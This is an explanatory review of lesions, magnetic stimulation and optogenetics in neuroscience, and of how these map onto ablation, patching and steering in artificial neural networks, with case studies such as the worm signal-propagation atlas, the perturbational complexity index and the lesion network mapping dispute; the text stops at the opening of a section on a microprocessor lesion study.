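# Lesions, magnetic stimulation and optogenetics as models for studying artificial neural networks

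## How lesions, magnetic stimulation and optogenetics reveal connections

In a perturbation experiment, a researcher deliberately changes the activity or structure of one part of a system and measures what changes elsewhere, to learn how the parts influence one another. The practice is old in neuroscience, where early maps of human brain function came from patients with brain injuries and from surgeons who applied electric current to patients' brains. More recently, computer scientists have begun to perturb artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. Engineers choose a network's general design, but an automatic training process sets the numbers inside it (billions of them in a large language model), and nobody knows in advance what any one part will do. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of such research, describes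 a growing body of "AI neuroscience" in which researchers record from large language models and perturb them.

When two brain regions become active together, recordings alone cannot show whether one drives the other or a third region drives both. Disturbing one of the two regions helps to settle this, because a change in the other then has a known cause. Ideally, experimenters would compare the disturbed brain with what the same brain would have done at the same moment without the disturbance. Nobody can observe that, so they compare disturbed trials with undisturbed ones and try to keep everything else equal.

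### Three ways to disturb a brain

A lesion is the damage or removal of brain tissue. In animal experiments, a surgeon removes a chosen area before or after the animal learns a task. Researchers studying people rely on existing damage from strokes and injuries. A lesion can only remove activity at the damaged site, but it may also change how distant regions that received input from that site behave.

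Sullivan (2016), in *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress*, a philosophical study of these techniques, explains why lesions are crude in both space and time. The surgeon may miss part of the intended area or damage its neighbours, and can check only after the animal's death. While the animal recovers from surgery, the rest of its brain can reorganise, and another area may take over the lost function. So even if the animal performs well, the missing area may have mattered before the operation.

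Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) needs no surgery. An operator places a coil near the scalp, and its rapidly changing magnetic field induces an electric field in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. This electric field can excite or inhibit neurons, according to the review *Brain Modeling for Control* (2022), and operators deliver it as single pulses, pairs or repeated trains. Other devices pass weak currents through the scalp, which shift brain activity diffusely but are too weak to make neurons fire. TMS activates cortex directly, and its effects then spread through the networks that the stimulated area belongs to, according to *Roadmap towards Personalized Approaches and Safety Considerations in Non-Ionizing Radiation* (2025). Experimenters can therefore study connections by pulsing one site and recording the response at others with scalp electrodes or a scanner.

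TMS can be timed precisely because each pulse is very short, but it is spatially coarse because the field reaches neurons of every kind in the patch under the coil. The effect of a single pulse is temporary, but stimulation can also change how excitable the tissue is, through processes that resemble those of ordinary learning.

A TMS pulse makes neurons fire, but it often interferes with a task the person is performing, which is why researchers began calling TMS a "virtual lesion". They have not agreed on how the pulse interferes. It might suppress the signal that the task requires, or it might add random activity that masks it. The same pulse can also help or hinder depending on how excitable the neurons already are. In *Mechanism of Neural Interference by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Miyawaki and Okada (2003) simulated a pulse in a model population of neurons to investigate whether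 the interference arises inside single cells or from the way the cells interact.

Optogenetics gives the experimenter much finer control but requires genetic engineering. Researchers first make chosen neurons produce opsins, which are light-sensitive proteins. They either inject a virus that carries the opsin gene into a brain area or breed animals that already have the gene there. The opsins settle in the cell membrane as ion channels. An implant then shines light on those neurons at the chosen moment, which opens the channels and activates or silences the cells, depending on the opsin. Sullivan writes that researchers can control a restricted population of neurons with millisecond precision while the animal is awake and busy with a task. Activity in the area should return to normal when the light goes off.

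Optogenetics can both add and remove activity at the same site in the same animal. Sullivan thinks the popular view of what this lets experimenters prove, which the neuroscientist Michael Häusser has put forward, goes further than the evidence supports. On that view, they can prove both that a behaviour needs a group of neurons (silencing them stops it) and that those neurons are enough to produce it (activating them starts it). But experimenters commonly intervene at one place, watch one behaviour, and never look at the regions in between. If a flash of light in one region halts a movement, that region may be necessary for the movement, or the sudden change may have disrupted a downstream region that produces it. A precise intervention does not by itself rule out such off-target effects, and Sullivan recommends comparing optogenetics with older techniques whose errors researchers already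 understand.

### Three meanings of "connection"

Neuroscientists use "connectivity" to mean three things. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, which consists of synapses between neurons or, at a larger scale, bundles of fibres between regions. Functional connectivity is statistical association, so two regions are functionally connected if their activities rise and fall together, whatever the reason. Effective connectivity is the causal influence that one part has on another.

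None of these kinds of connectivity can substitute for the others. A physical connection may carry almost no influence in a given situation, and two regions with no direct connection may influence each other through a third. Some statistical methods estimate effective connectivity from recordings alone. Granger causality, for instance, tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another. But an unmeasured common cause can make one signal appear to influence another when it doesn't, and this error is much less likely when researchers perturb a region directly.

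The natural way to write down the results of many perturbations is a perturbation map. This is a table with a row for each part that the experimenter perturbs and a column for each part that the experimenter measures. Entry (i, j) is the mean activity of part j when the experimenter perturbs part i, minus the mean activity of part j when the experimenter does not:

M(i, j) = mean of j with i perturbed − mean of j with i unperturbed

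Row i of the map lists the effects of disturbing part i, and column j lists the effects on part j of disturbing each part. Unlike a table of correlations, the map need not be symmetric, because i may influence j without j influencing i. In a brain, the effects must be averaged over trials because activity varies from one trial to the next even when the experimenter changes nothing. The entries also depend on the type of disturbance, so silencing each part and exciting each part produce separate maps, which can differ by more than a sign.

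### A network of three units

A small example makes these distinctions concrete. Take three units, A, B and C, each of which holds a single number. A receives its value from outside. The other two follow fixed rules:

B = 2A

C = B − 1.5A

A connects to C by two routes. The direct link has a strength of −1.5, and the indirect route, through B, has a strength of 2 × 1 = 2.

When A is 1, B is 2 and C is 0.5. Raising A to 2 raises B to 4 and C to 4 − 3 = 1. C rises by 0.5 even though the direct link from A to C is negative. This rise is the total influence of A on C, summed over the route through B and the direct route: 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. To measure the direct influence, the experimenter has to hold B at 2 while raising A to 2. C then becomes 2 − 3 = −1, a fall of 1.5. In a brain, it is seldom possible to hold every intermediate region constant, so a perturbation map usually contains total influences,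 and an entry can be positive even when the direct connection is negative.

Someone who only recorded from this network would do worse, because the recordings would show no sign of the negative link. Without intervention, C is always exactly half of A, and A, B and C are perfectly positively correlated.

We can also remove B by setting it to zero. With A at 1, this lowers C from 0.5 to −1.5, a change of −2. The next table gives the complete maps for both kinds of perturbation, each starting from A = 1.

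| Unit perturbed | Change after raising it by 1 | Change after setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | A +1, B +2, C +0.5 | A −1, B −2, C −0.5 |
| B | A 0, B +1, C +1 | A 0, B −2, C −2 |
| C | A 0, B 0, C +1 | A 0, B 0, C −0.5 |

In B's row, stimulation changes C by 1 and removal changes it by −2, because removal takes away B's entire contribution and B was at 2. If A had been at 0, B would also have been at 0, and removing it would have changed nothing, but raising B by 1 would still have raised C by 1. Removal measures what a part is contributing at the moment, while stimulation measures how the rest of the system would respond if the part were more active. If removing an idle part has no effect, the part may still be connected.

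In larger systems the two tests can disagree about whether a part matters at all. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised artificial network in which several components, called carriers, push towards the same decision. In its example, the decision flips only if the total shifts by more than 1, and removing any single carrier shifts it by one half, so no single removal flips the decision. But replacing any one carrier's activity with its activity from a different input does flip it. Each carrier is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a researcher who ran only one of the two experiments would be misled. Because the theorem concerns a simplified model, it shows that the disagreement can happen, but not how often. It is also a reason to be careful with Häusser's pair of tests, since passing one doesn't guarantee passing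 the other.

### The parts of an artificial network

The three-unit network is a small artificial neural network. Its units are simple calculations arranged in a row, and the numbers 2, 1 and −1.5 are its weights, the fixed strengths with which one unit's value feeds into another's. A real network has far more units and weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and usually passes the sum through a simple curved or kinked function. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. A part's activation is the number (or list of numbers) it produces for a given input. Activations change with every input, while weights change only during training.

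Most of today's language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back. A change that enters the stream at one layer is available to all later layers, so perturbing any part of the network can affect the output through many indirect routes.

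Researchers on transformers therefore need the distinction between total and direct influence at least as much as neuroscientists do. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the components that move information between tokens, separates direct, indirect and total effects. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes how to measure them. An experimenter can replace a component's activation for every later component that takes it as input, or along a single edge, so that only one component receives the altered value. In the three-unit network, the second procedure changes the value of A that C receives but not the value that B receives.

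A gradient is the rate at which an output changes for a very small change in an input or activation. In the three-unit example, the gradient of C with respect to A is 0.5 when B is allowed to change. A Jacobian is a table of the gradients of many outputs with respect to many inputs or activations, so it resembles a perturbation map for very small changes. The gradients in the example predict the effect of a perturbation of any size exactly, because the rules contain only multiplication and addition. In networks with curved or kinked functions, the gradient gives only an estimate of the effect of a large change.

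### Which operation corresponds to which technique

Lesions have the most straightforward counterpart, ablation, in which an experimenter removes the contribution of part of the network by overwriting its activation, for example with zero or an average value. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian and colleagues, 2018) took the idea explicitly from neuroscience and applied it to several network designs to look for parallels with biological brains. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020), a primer, includes lesioning among the many neuroscience methods that researchers can apply directly to artificial networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) draws the same parallel within a formal theory, in which a *hard intervention* replaces the rule for a variable with a constant and a *soft intervention* replaces it with a different rule. In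 the three-unit network, removing B is a hard intervention that changes "B = 2A" to "B = 0", while raising B by 1 is a soft intervention that changes it to "B = 2A + 1".

Setting a unit's activation to zero is not quite like making a lesion, because dead tissue is physically silent, while a unit at zero may still contribute something. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning as an activation, so they consider the average a slightly more principled replacement.

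Researchers who compare language models with stroke patients often prefer to damage the models by adding noise to their weights. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) calls this "lesioning". It multiplies each targeted weight *w* in a layer by 1 + ε, where ε is a random number with mean zero, and a larger spread of ε means more severe damage. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) defends the use of noise because it can be mild or severe, whereas zeroing activations tends to cause sudden collapse. It also likens the noise to a psychological model of speech production in which weaker connections degrade processing throughout. That argument supports noise as a model of impaired processing, but noise is less convincing as a model of the lesion itself, since a stroke kills tissue in one place and the noise distorts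 connections across a whole layer.

Both interpretability researchers and cognitive scientists have compared optogenetics to interventions on artificial networks. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), compares it to ablating artificial neurons or forcing them to chosen activations, which anyone can do easily. The cognitive scientists Ku, Campbell and colleagues, in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), compare it to activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another, and to methods that manipulate learned features. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to an activation while the network runs, is one of these feature methods. Like optogenetics, all these operations are selective and can push activity up as well as down. However, a patch reproduces the exact pattern from another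 run, while light makes a population of cells fire or keeps it quiet without reproducing the pattern the cells would have produced in another situation.

*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) suggests a counterpart to microstimulation, an older technique in which neuroscientists pass a weak current through an electrode. The paper's version changes the biases in one layer of an image classifier in proportion to how active each unit already is. An electrode's current isn't scaled to each cell's activity in this way, and which cells it reaches depends largely on where they are.

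TMS has no settled counterpart in artificial neural networks, and none of these works proposes one. If TMS interferes with a task by adding random neural activity, a reasonable candidate is a brief burst of random noise across many units at once. If it suppresses the signal instead, ablating a large group of units would be closer. The pulse's duration and timing are also hard to translate, because a transformer has layers and tokens rather than milliseconds. The experimenter has to choose which of the two should represent time.

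| Technique on brains | Operation on artificial networks | Who proposed the pairing | Where it is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Ablation of activations | Lillian and colleagues; Yang and Wang; Geiger and colleagues | Ablation is exact and reversible, and zero need not mean "absent" |
| Lesion from stroke | Random noise on weights | *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*; *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* | A stroke destroys tissue; noise distorts connections throughout a layer |
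| Optogenetics | Setting activations to chosen values | Olah | Light does not impose an exact value on each cell |
| Optogenetics | Activation patching, manipulation of features | Ku and colleagues | A patch imposes a whole pattern from another run |
| Microstimulation | Changing biases in one layer | *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* | The push grows with a unit's own activity |
| TMS | Brief noise across many units | None of these works; it follows from one theory of TMS | The mechanism of TMS is in dispute, and "brief" has no clear equivalent |

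### What the experimenter gains by leaving the brain

Olah's essay mostly lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. A neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, and eventually loses access to them. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit's response to millions of inputs and return later to the same, unchanged units. Other researchers can download the network and study the same units. The connections are also available in more detail than any brain map provides. Even a complete diagram of a brain's connections would not show how strong each one is or whether it excites or inhibits, while an artificial network's weights specify both.

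Most artificial networks have no internal noise, as Lindsay (2022) observes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, so the same input produces the same activations each time. A chatbot's answers vary because a program picks each word at random from the probabilities that the network has computed. To measure the effect of a perturbation on a single input in a noiseless network, an experimenter needs only one perturbed run and one unperturbed run. The unperturbed run shows what the same system would have done at the same step without the disturbance, which nobody can observe in a brain. Averaging over different inputs is still useful, but averaging over repeated runs to remove noise is unnecessary.

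Because its weights are fixed, an ablated network does not heal or rewire itself before the test, which removes the main confound of lesion studies. Undoing the ablation also restores the original network exactly. Another advantage is that researchers can calculate gradients in an artificial network. They cannot do this in living tissue, because the calculation requires the rule that every unit follows, and nobody knows those rules for a brain. Geiger and colleagues write that researchers can measure and manipulate the small-scale variables of deep learning models "with perfect precision and accuracy".

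These methods all require access to the network itself. Ku and colleagues note that the weights of many leading systems are unavailable outside the companies that built them. Outside researchers can study only the behaviour of those systems, so they have less access than a neuroscientist who can place an electrode in a brain.

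## What perturbation maps of real brains have shown

The most nearly complete perturbation map of a nervous system is for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which also has the most mature wiring diagram of any animal. Every worm has the same named neurons, so researchers can combine measurements from many animals in one table. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) provides such a table for the worm's head, which contains 188 neurons.

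### A worm's head, one neuron at a time

The researchers engineered worms whose neurons produce one protein that activates the cell under purple light and another that glows more brightly when the cell is active. They aimed a laser at a single neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and filmed the others to see which responded. They stimulated another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm. The 113 worms were awake but could not move.

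The team measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, between one and 59 times each. They then checked each pair for evidence that the second neuron reliably responds to the first, and for evidence that it reliably does not. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, met the strict criteria for a connection. Many of the other 94% met neither set of criteria, so they may still be connected. Responses varied from trial to trial and from worm to worm, sometimes in sign, and a pair that responded only occasionally could not qualify as connected.

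Each entry in this map is the total influence of one neuron on another. Among the connected pairs, the shortest anatomical path averaged 2.1 steps, so signals often either pass through other neurons or bypass the wiring. About 11% of the connections were inhibitory, but the true share is probably higher because an experimenter can detect inhibition only in a neuron that was already active.

The wiring diagram predicted these measurements poorly. Many pairs of neurons with a direct synaptic connection met the criteria for not influencing each other. This comparison is a little unfair, because a synapse is only one path between two neurons and the map covers all of them. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, taking the strength of each connection from the anatomy and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and activated the simulated neurons one at a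 time. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost nothing. Over all pairs, R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was below zero, meaning that the simulation did worse than predicting the same average response for every pair.

One possible reason is that the simulation had the wrong strengths and signs for the connections. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical but excites it with another. So the team fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The fit improved but remained poor, which suggested that some signals travelled outside the wiring.

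Neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons don't touch. To test the effect of these signals, the researchers repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. The mutants had a smaller proportion of connected pairs, and their responses matched the anatomy better, though still not well. In normal worms, some of these signals acted in less than a second. These signals therefore explain part of the mismatch. The simulation may account for some of the rest, since it relied on standard assumptions about how quickly neurons respond.

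The atlas also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did, which is a good argument for perturbing a brain even when its wiring is known. The argument is weaker for an artificial network, because its weights are known and no signals travel outside its connections. Perturbing such a network is useful mainly because nobody can work out the combined effect of millions of connections by reading their weights.

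### Single neurons in the mouse's visual cortex

A mouse's cortex has far too many neurons for a complete table of which neurons influence which, and individual neurons cannot be matched from one mouse to the next. Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, instead looked for general rules about these influences in the primary visual cortex (V1), where most neurons respond best to a particular kind of stimulus, such as stripes at a certain angle. While awake mice watched moving stripes, the researchers used light to activate one excitatory neuron and recorded its neighbours. For comparison, they aimed the same light at spots where no cell was sensitive to it. They calculated the neuron's influence on each neighbour by subtracting the neighbour's activity in the comparison condition from its activity when the neuron was activated,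 a method they call influence mapping.

The activated neurons were excitatory, but on average they suppressed the cells around them. An excitatory neuron can do this by exciting inhibitory neurons, which then suppress other cells. The sign reversed in the same way in the previous section's three-unit network, where a direct link was negative but the total influence was positive.

The suppression was stronger between neurons that prefer similar stimuli than between neurons that prefer different ones. Activating a single neuron reduced the population's response to that neuron's preferred stimulus by around 2%. Chettih and Harvey call this feature competition and suggest that it reduces redundancy between neurons. Neurons with similar preferences tend to become active together because the same stimulus drives them, so someone who only recorded from V1 could easily have concluded that they excite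 one another.

### Magnetic pulses in waking and sleeping people

Researchers cannot routinely do such experiments on healthy people, but they can apply a TMS pulse through the skull and record the response with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. In *Breakdown of Cortical Effective Connectivity During Sleep* (2005), Massimini and colleagues stimulated the premotor cortex, which helps plan movement. In awake volunteers, the stimulated site responded after about 15 milliseconds, and waves of activity then moved to connected areas several centimetres away. In deep, mostly dreamless sleep (non-REM sleep), the first response was stronger, but it died out quickly and did not spread.

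The brain's fibres stay connected during sleep, so structural connectivity was essentially the same in sleep and wakefulness, but effective connectivity changed. A perturbation map therefore describes a brain in a particular state, and an experimenter who mapped only sleeping people would miss most of the long-distance influences. Artificial networks depend on their current input in a similar way, because a unit's effect on the next layer can vary with the activity of the other units.

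Casali and colleagues (2013) turned the difference between these two responses into a number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. The idea is that a conscious brain should respond to a pulse in a way that is both widespread and varied. The calculation has five steps:

1. Apply many pulses to the same site and average the EEG responses, so that activity unrelated to the pulse cancels out.
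2. Estimate which patches of cortex produced the voltages on the scalp.
3. Make a table with a row for each patch and a column for each moment after the pulse. Write 1 where the patch's activity differs significantly from its activity before the pulse, and 0 everywhere else.
4. Compress the table with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which counts how many distinct pieces are needed to build it. Call this count *c*.
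5. Correct the count for the size of the table and the proportion of 1s in it.

The correction in the last step is

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

where *L* is the number of entries in the table. *H* measures how evenly the table is divided between 1s and 0s. If *p* is the proportion of 1s, then H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 when the two are equally common and approaches 0 when one of them is rare. Without this correction, a table with few 1s would get a low score simply because it is mostly empty. A large table of random digits scores close to 1.

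Two short strings show what the compression measures. Both have sixteen digits, six of which are 1s:

0000000000111111

0001101001000101

The algorithm reads from left to right and ends a piece as soon as it can no longer copy that piece from earlier digits. It divides the first string into three pieces (0, 0000000001 and 11111) and the second into six (0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101). The second string is more complex even though it contains the same number of 1s.

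The table of a brain's responses can have low complexity for two reasons. If the response stays near the stimulated site, as in deep sleep, most rows contain only 0s. If the whole cortex rises and falls together, the response is widespread but the rows are identical. PCI is high only when many areas respond and their responses differ.

Casali and colleagues obtained index values from 0.44 to 0.67 in healthy people who were awake, and from 0.12 to 0.31 in people in non-REM sleep or under one of three anaesthetics. Patients in a vegetative state scored in the lower range, while patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, scored in the waking range. Minimally conscious patients fell in between. The index suits such patients because it doesn't require them to move or speak.

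PCI discards most of what a perturbation map contains, including which area influenced which. It can also pick up the brain's responses to the coil's click and its tap on the scalp, rather than to the magnetic field, so experimenters usually play a masking noise. PCI separated these groups well, but that does not establish that complexity makes a brain conscious.

### Effects far from the damage

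In all of these experiments, researchers added activity and watched it spread. When they remove activity instead, they usually want to know what the inactive part normally does, and they judge this from behaviour. This is harder because the effects of removing activity spread too.

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, removed V1 in seven mice and later found that the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to V1, had lost a large share of its neurons on the damaged side. If such a mouse sees poorly, the cause may be the missing cortex or the loss of neurons in the thalamus. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of experiments on the auditory cortex, report that this kind of loss is so regular in hearing research that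 researchers treat it as a sign of a successful lesion. They add that a lesion can also damage blood vessels and cut fibres that only pass through the area.

The method used to make a lesion affects what it damages. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, explain that removing tissue by suction usually cuts the passing fibres, whereas certain injected toxins kill neurons and spare the fibres. Two lesions of the same area may therefore disconnect different parts of the brain. Temporary disruption can even have the opposite effect to permanent damage. People with permanent damage to the frontal eye fields, which help to control gaze, are worse at suppressing eye movements, but in another experiment, disrupting the same area with TMS improved this ability.

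A lesion with no visible effect is just as difficult to interpret. Slonina and colleagues describe a sound localisation experiment that targeted the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone. Inactivating both together produced the severe deficit that earlier studies had attributed to the primary area alone, but inactivating either one by itself did not. Experimenters who disable only one element at a time can miss functions that more than one element supports.

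The effect of a lesion also depends on the task. Animals without auditory cortex find it very hard to tell a rising tone from a falling one if both cover the same range of frequencies. The deficit is mild if the ranges only partly overlap, because the animal can listen to the first or last frequency instead of working out the direction. An experimenter who used only the easier version would wrongly conclude that auditory cortex contributes little to hearing changes in pitch.

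### Sudden silencing and permanent loss

Temporary silencing was meant to avoid many of these problems, because it gives distant neurons no time to die and other areas little time to take over. But Otchy and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed that it has another serious problem, which is that suddenly silencing one area can disrupt others.

In songbirds, a brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which helps to control song. Suddenly silencing Nif badly disrupted the birds' learned songs, but after researchers destroyed Nif permanently, the songs recovered within days. The songs could therefore recover without Nif, although the effect of silencing it would usually be taken as evidence that Nif contains something essential to them. Similarly, in rats, temporarily inactivating the motor cortex disrupted a learned movement that recovers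 after permanent lesions.

In the birds, silencing Nif disrupted the song by disturbing activity in HVC, a downstream area that normally receives input from Nif. After a permanent lesion, activity in HVC returned to normal over the same few days as the song. This is consistent with homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to adjust their sensitivity until they are about as active as before. HVC could function without information from Nif, but not immediately after the sudden loss of that input.

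Neuroscientists call an area instructive if it supplies information that the behaviour uses, and permissive if it supplies only background activity that keeps another area working. Silencing either kind stops the behaviour, so a single silencing experiment cannot distinguish them. In the songbirds, Nif appears to be permissive.

Researchers can make the same mistake with artificial networks. A unit might produce nearly the same value for every input, and later layers might depend on that value even though it gives them no information. Setting the unit to zero would then damage the output, and a careless researcher might conclude that the unit computes something important. Replacing its activation with the average would do almost no harm, because this removes only the small variation between inputs. Researchers also can't wait for the network to recover, as Otchy and colleagues did, if its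 weights are fixed.

An animal that recovers from a permanent lesion may have learned to use a different circuit. For this reason, Slonina and colleagues doubt other researchers' argument that recovery always means the lesioned area was permissive. Experiments on other areas have not resolved the disagreement. Quintana and colleagues describe an experiment on the barrel cortex, which processes signals from a rodent's whiskers. Silencing it impaired a whisker task, but animals recovered from permanent lesions in about two days. Recovery depended on experience with the task, which could indicate relearning. In another experiment, mice could tell tones apart again within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but did not recover when experimenters silenced it with light for the same length of time. Lesions may therefore trigger some compensation that silencing does not.

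Quintana and colleagues designed a three-stage experiment to distinguish between the possibilities. They trained 13 mice to report faint visual patterns and engineered the mice so that light would silence V1.

In the first stage, the light silenced V1 in only a third of the trials, and the mice did much worse in those trials. In the second stage, the light stayed on throughout every session for six consecutive days. By the first full day the mice had largely recovered, and their performance did not differ significantly from their earlier performance with the light off. In the third stage, the light again silenced V1 in only a third of the trials, and the impairment returned on the first day. Brief silencing should no longer have mattered if V1 were merely permissive and another area had adjusted to its absence, or if the mice had permanently switched to a different circuit.

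The paper concludes that V1 is instructive and is the circuit mice use by default, but that they can use another when V1 is unavailable. In the second stage, the mice's success rate in the first fifth of a session matched that at the end of the session before. This counts against the objection that the other area might have adjusted during the second stage and then lost its adjustment overnight, when V1 was working normally. If it had, the mice should have started each session badly and improved as it went on.

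However, the silencing was incomplete. In recordings, constant light reduced the average firing rate in V1 by 76%. Slonina and colleagues warn that connected areas may still use this kind of residual activity as a signal. The mice may have switched to another circuit, as the experimenters believe, or they may have learned to use the remaining V1 activity. Mice with V1 removed partially recovered, which suggests that another circuit can take over at least some of V1's role.

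### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Patients with the same symptom often have brain damage in different places. Lesion network mapping, which Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and others introduced in 2015, is meant to explain how this can happen. If the damaged places all belong to one network, disrupting that network may cause the symptom.

*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) uses a typical version of the procedure. The researchers outlined the lesions of 61 patients on a standard brain. For each lesion, they used scans of 1,000 healthy young adults to calculate how strongly activity at the lesion's location correlated with activity everywhere else in the brain. They kept only the strongest correlations, which gave a map of the areas normally connected to that location. They then counted how many of the 61 maps included each point in the brain.

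Lesion network mapping uses real lesions, but researchers don't measure how a lesion changed the patient's network. They estimate the connections from correlated activity in other people's healthy brains. They then combine the lesions with this functional connectivity to draw conclusions about effective connectivity.

In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published a critique in *Nature Neuroscience*, *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. Van den Heuvel had noticed that the published map for psychosis looked like those for addiction and depression, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. He then found much the same map for migraine, insomnia and vertigo. His team tried the method on imaginary lesions in random places and got essentially the same map again. More than 200 studies have used lesion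 network mapping, and at least seven clinical trials rely on it.

A simplified version of the arithmetic shows why this can happen. Let C(r, j) be the correlation between regions *r* and *j* in healthy brains. If a group of patients has lesions in regions r₁ to r_N, their combined map at region *j* is roughly

map(j) = [C(r₁, j) + … + C(r_N, j)] / N

This is an average of rows from a single table. If the lesions are scattered widely, it approaches the average of all the rows, which is region *j*'s average correlation with the rest of the brain. The regions with the highest values are the hubs. Suppose a hub correlates at 0.6 with each of three regions, P, Q and R, which correlate with one another at only 0.1. If one disorder involves lesions in P and Q, and another in Q and R, both maps peak at the hub, although no lesion touched it and the two disorders may be unrelated. VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental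 concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026), an announcement from van den Heuvel's university, describes the problem as repeated sampling of the same standard map.

Defenders of the method said they already knew about the problem and had ways to deal with it. Boes told The Transmitter that his group compares patients with well-matched controls whose maps share the same nonspecific pattern. He also recommends checking whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients. Fox and his Harvard colleague Shan Siddiqi reanalysed their own data and concluded that the maps do differ between conditions. *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Siddiqi complained that the critics had left out such specificity tests. Fox conceded that his group had never published a clear "cookbook" for the analysis, so other users could easily have missed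 how important these tests are.

Researchers had been discussing some of the method's weaknesses for years. Cohen and Fox (2020), in *Reply*, answered critics who objected to the arbitrary cutoff for calling two regions connected, and accepted that the researcher chooses it. Another 2020 study found that the method failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke.

Van den Heuvel does not think further testing can rescue a method that draws every map from one connectome. His arithmetic argument is strong for lesions scattered at random, but it doesn't prove that real maps contain nothing specific. The lesions behind a particular symptom may be concentrated in certain places, and the average of their rows in the connectome would then differ from the overall average. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who was not involved in the critique, similarly told Askham that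 the maps overlap heavily, but that the critics have not shown that the maps carry no information about the condition.

Researchers can test whether a map shows anything beyond the hubs by comparing it with maps made from random lesions. In the preprint *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) move each patient's lesion to a random place in the brain, preserving its size and shape and keeping the overlap between lesions about the same. They then make a new map and repeat the process 10,000 times. A region counts only if its value in the patients' map is higher than the random maps usually show for that region. Hubs also score highly in the random maps, so their threshold is higher than that of other regions.

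After this test, the map for 40 patients with visual deficits was confined mainly to the visual cortex and the visual thalamus. The map for 43 patients with amnesia included the hippocampus, which is important for memory. No regions remained in the maps for migraine, for 100 artificial lesions, or for 100 lesions drawn from a mixture of ten disorders, although all three had shown high overlap before the test. So the critics were right that the ordinary procedure can produce a convincing map from lesions that have no disorder in common, but at least some of the published maps may still be sound. The migraine result is harder to interpret because that dataset consisted of just 11 locations where other studies had found reduced grey matter. A sample that small might fail the test even if migraine did have its own network.

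Passing the test is also fairly weak evidence, because it shows only that the lesions are not randomly placed, and strokes never are. Bell and Bultitude point out that stroke locations depend on the brain's arteries, so some regions are damaged much more often than others. In principle, a group of stroke patients could pass because of their blood vessels and not their symptom. The mixed lesions failed the test, which makes this somewhat less of a concern. A better comparison is with patients who have similar lesions but a different symptom.

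Cui and colleagues propose a second test of this kind, which directly compares related conditions. They applied it to anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own disability, comparing patients who did not recognise that they were paralysed with patients who did not recognise that they were blind. They estimated what the two groups' maps had in common and subtracted it from each. The remainder was mostly in the movement system for the first group and in the visual system for the second. The shared part included a region associated with awareness of one's own body.

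These results are plausible, but for lesions there is no independent record of the correct network to check them against. So the team also tried the method on brain activity recorded during ordinary tasks, where earlier research indicates which networks should appear. The maps for language, movement and social reasoning all showed the expected networks.

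## Tests on systems whose wiring is known

Researchers can't fully check a perturbation map of a human brain, because they don't know the mechanism it is meant to reveal. But they can apply the same mapping methods to a system that people built or simulated, and then inspect the system to see whether the conclusions a neuroscientist would draw are right.

### Disabling a microprocessor's transistors

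In an influential test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated a microprocessor and disabled each of its transistors (the tiny switches that make up the chip) in turn. After each lesion, they checked which video games the chip could still start. Disabling certain transistors stopped particular games from starting, as Fakhar and Hilgetag recount in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022).

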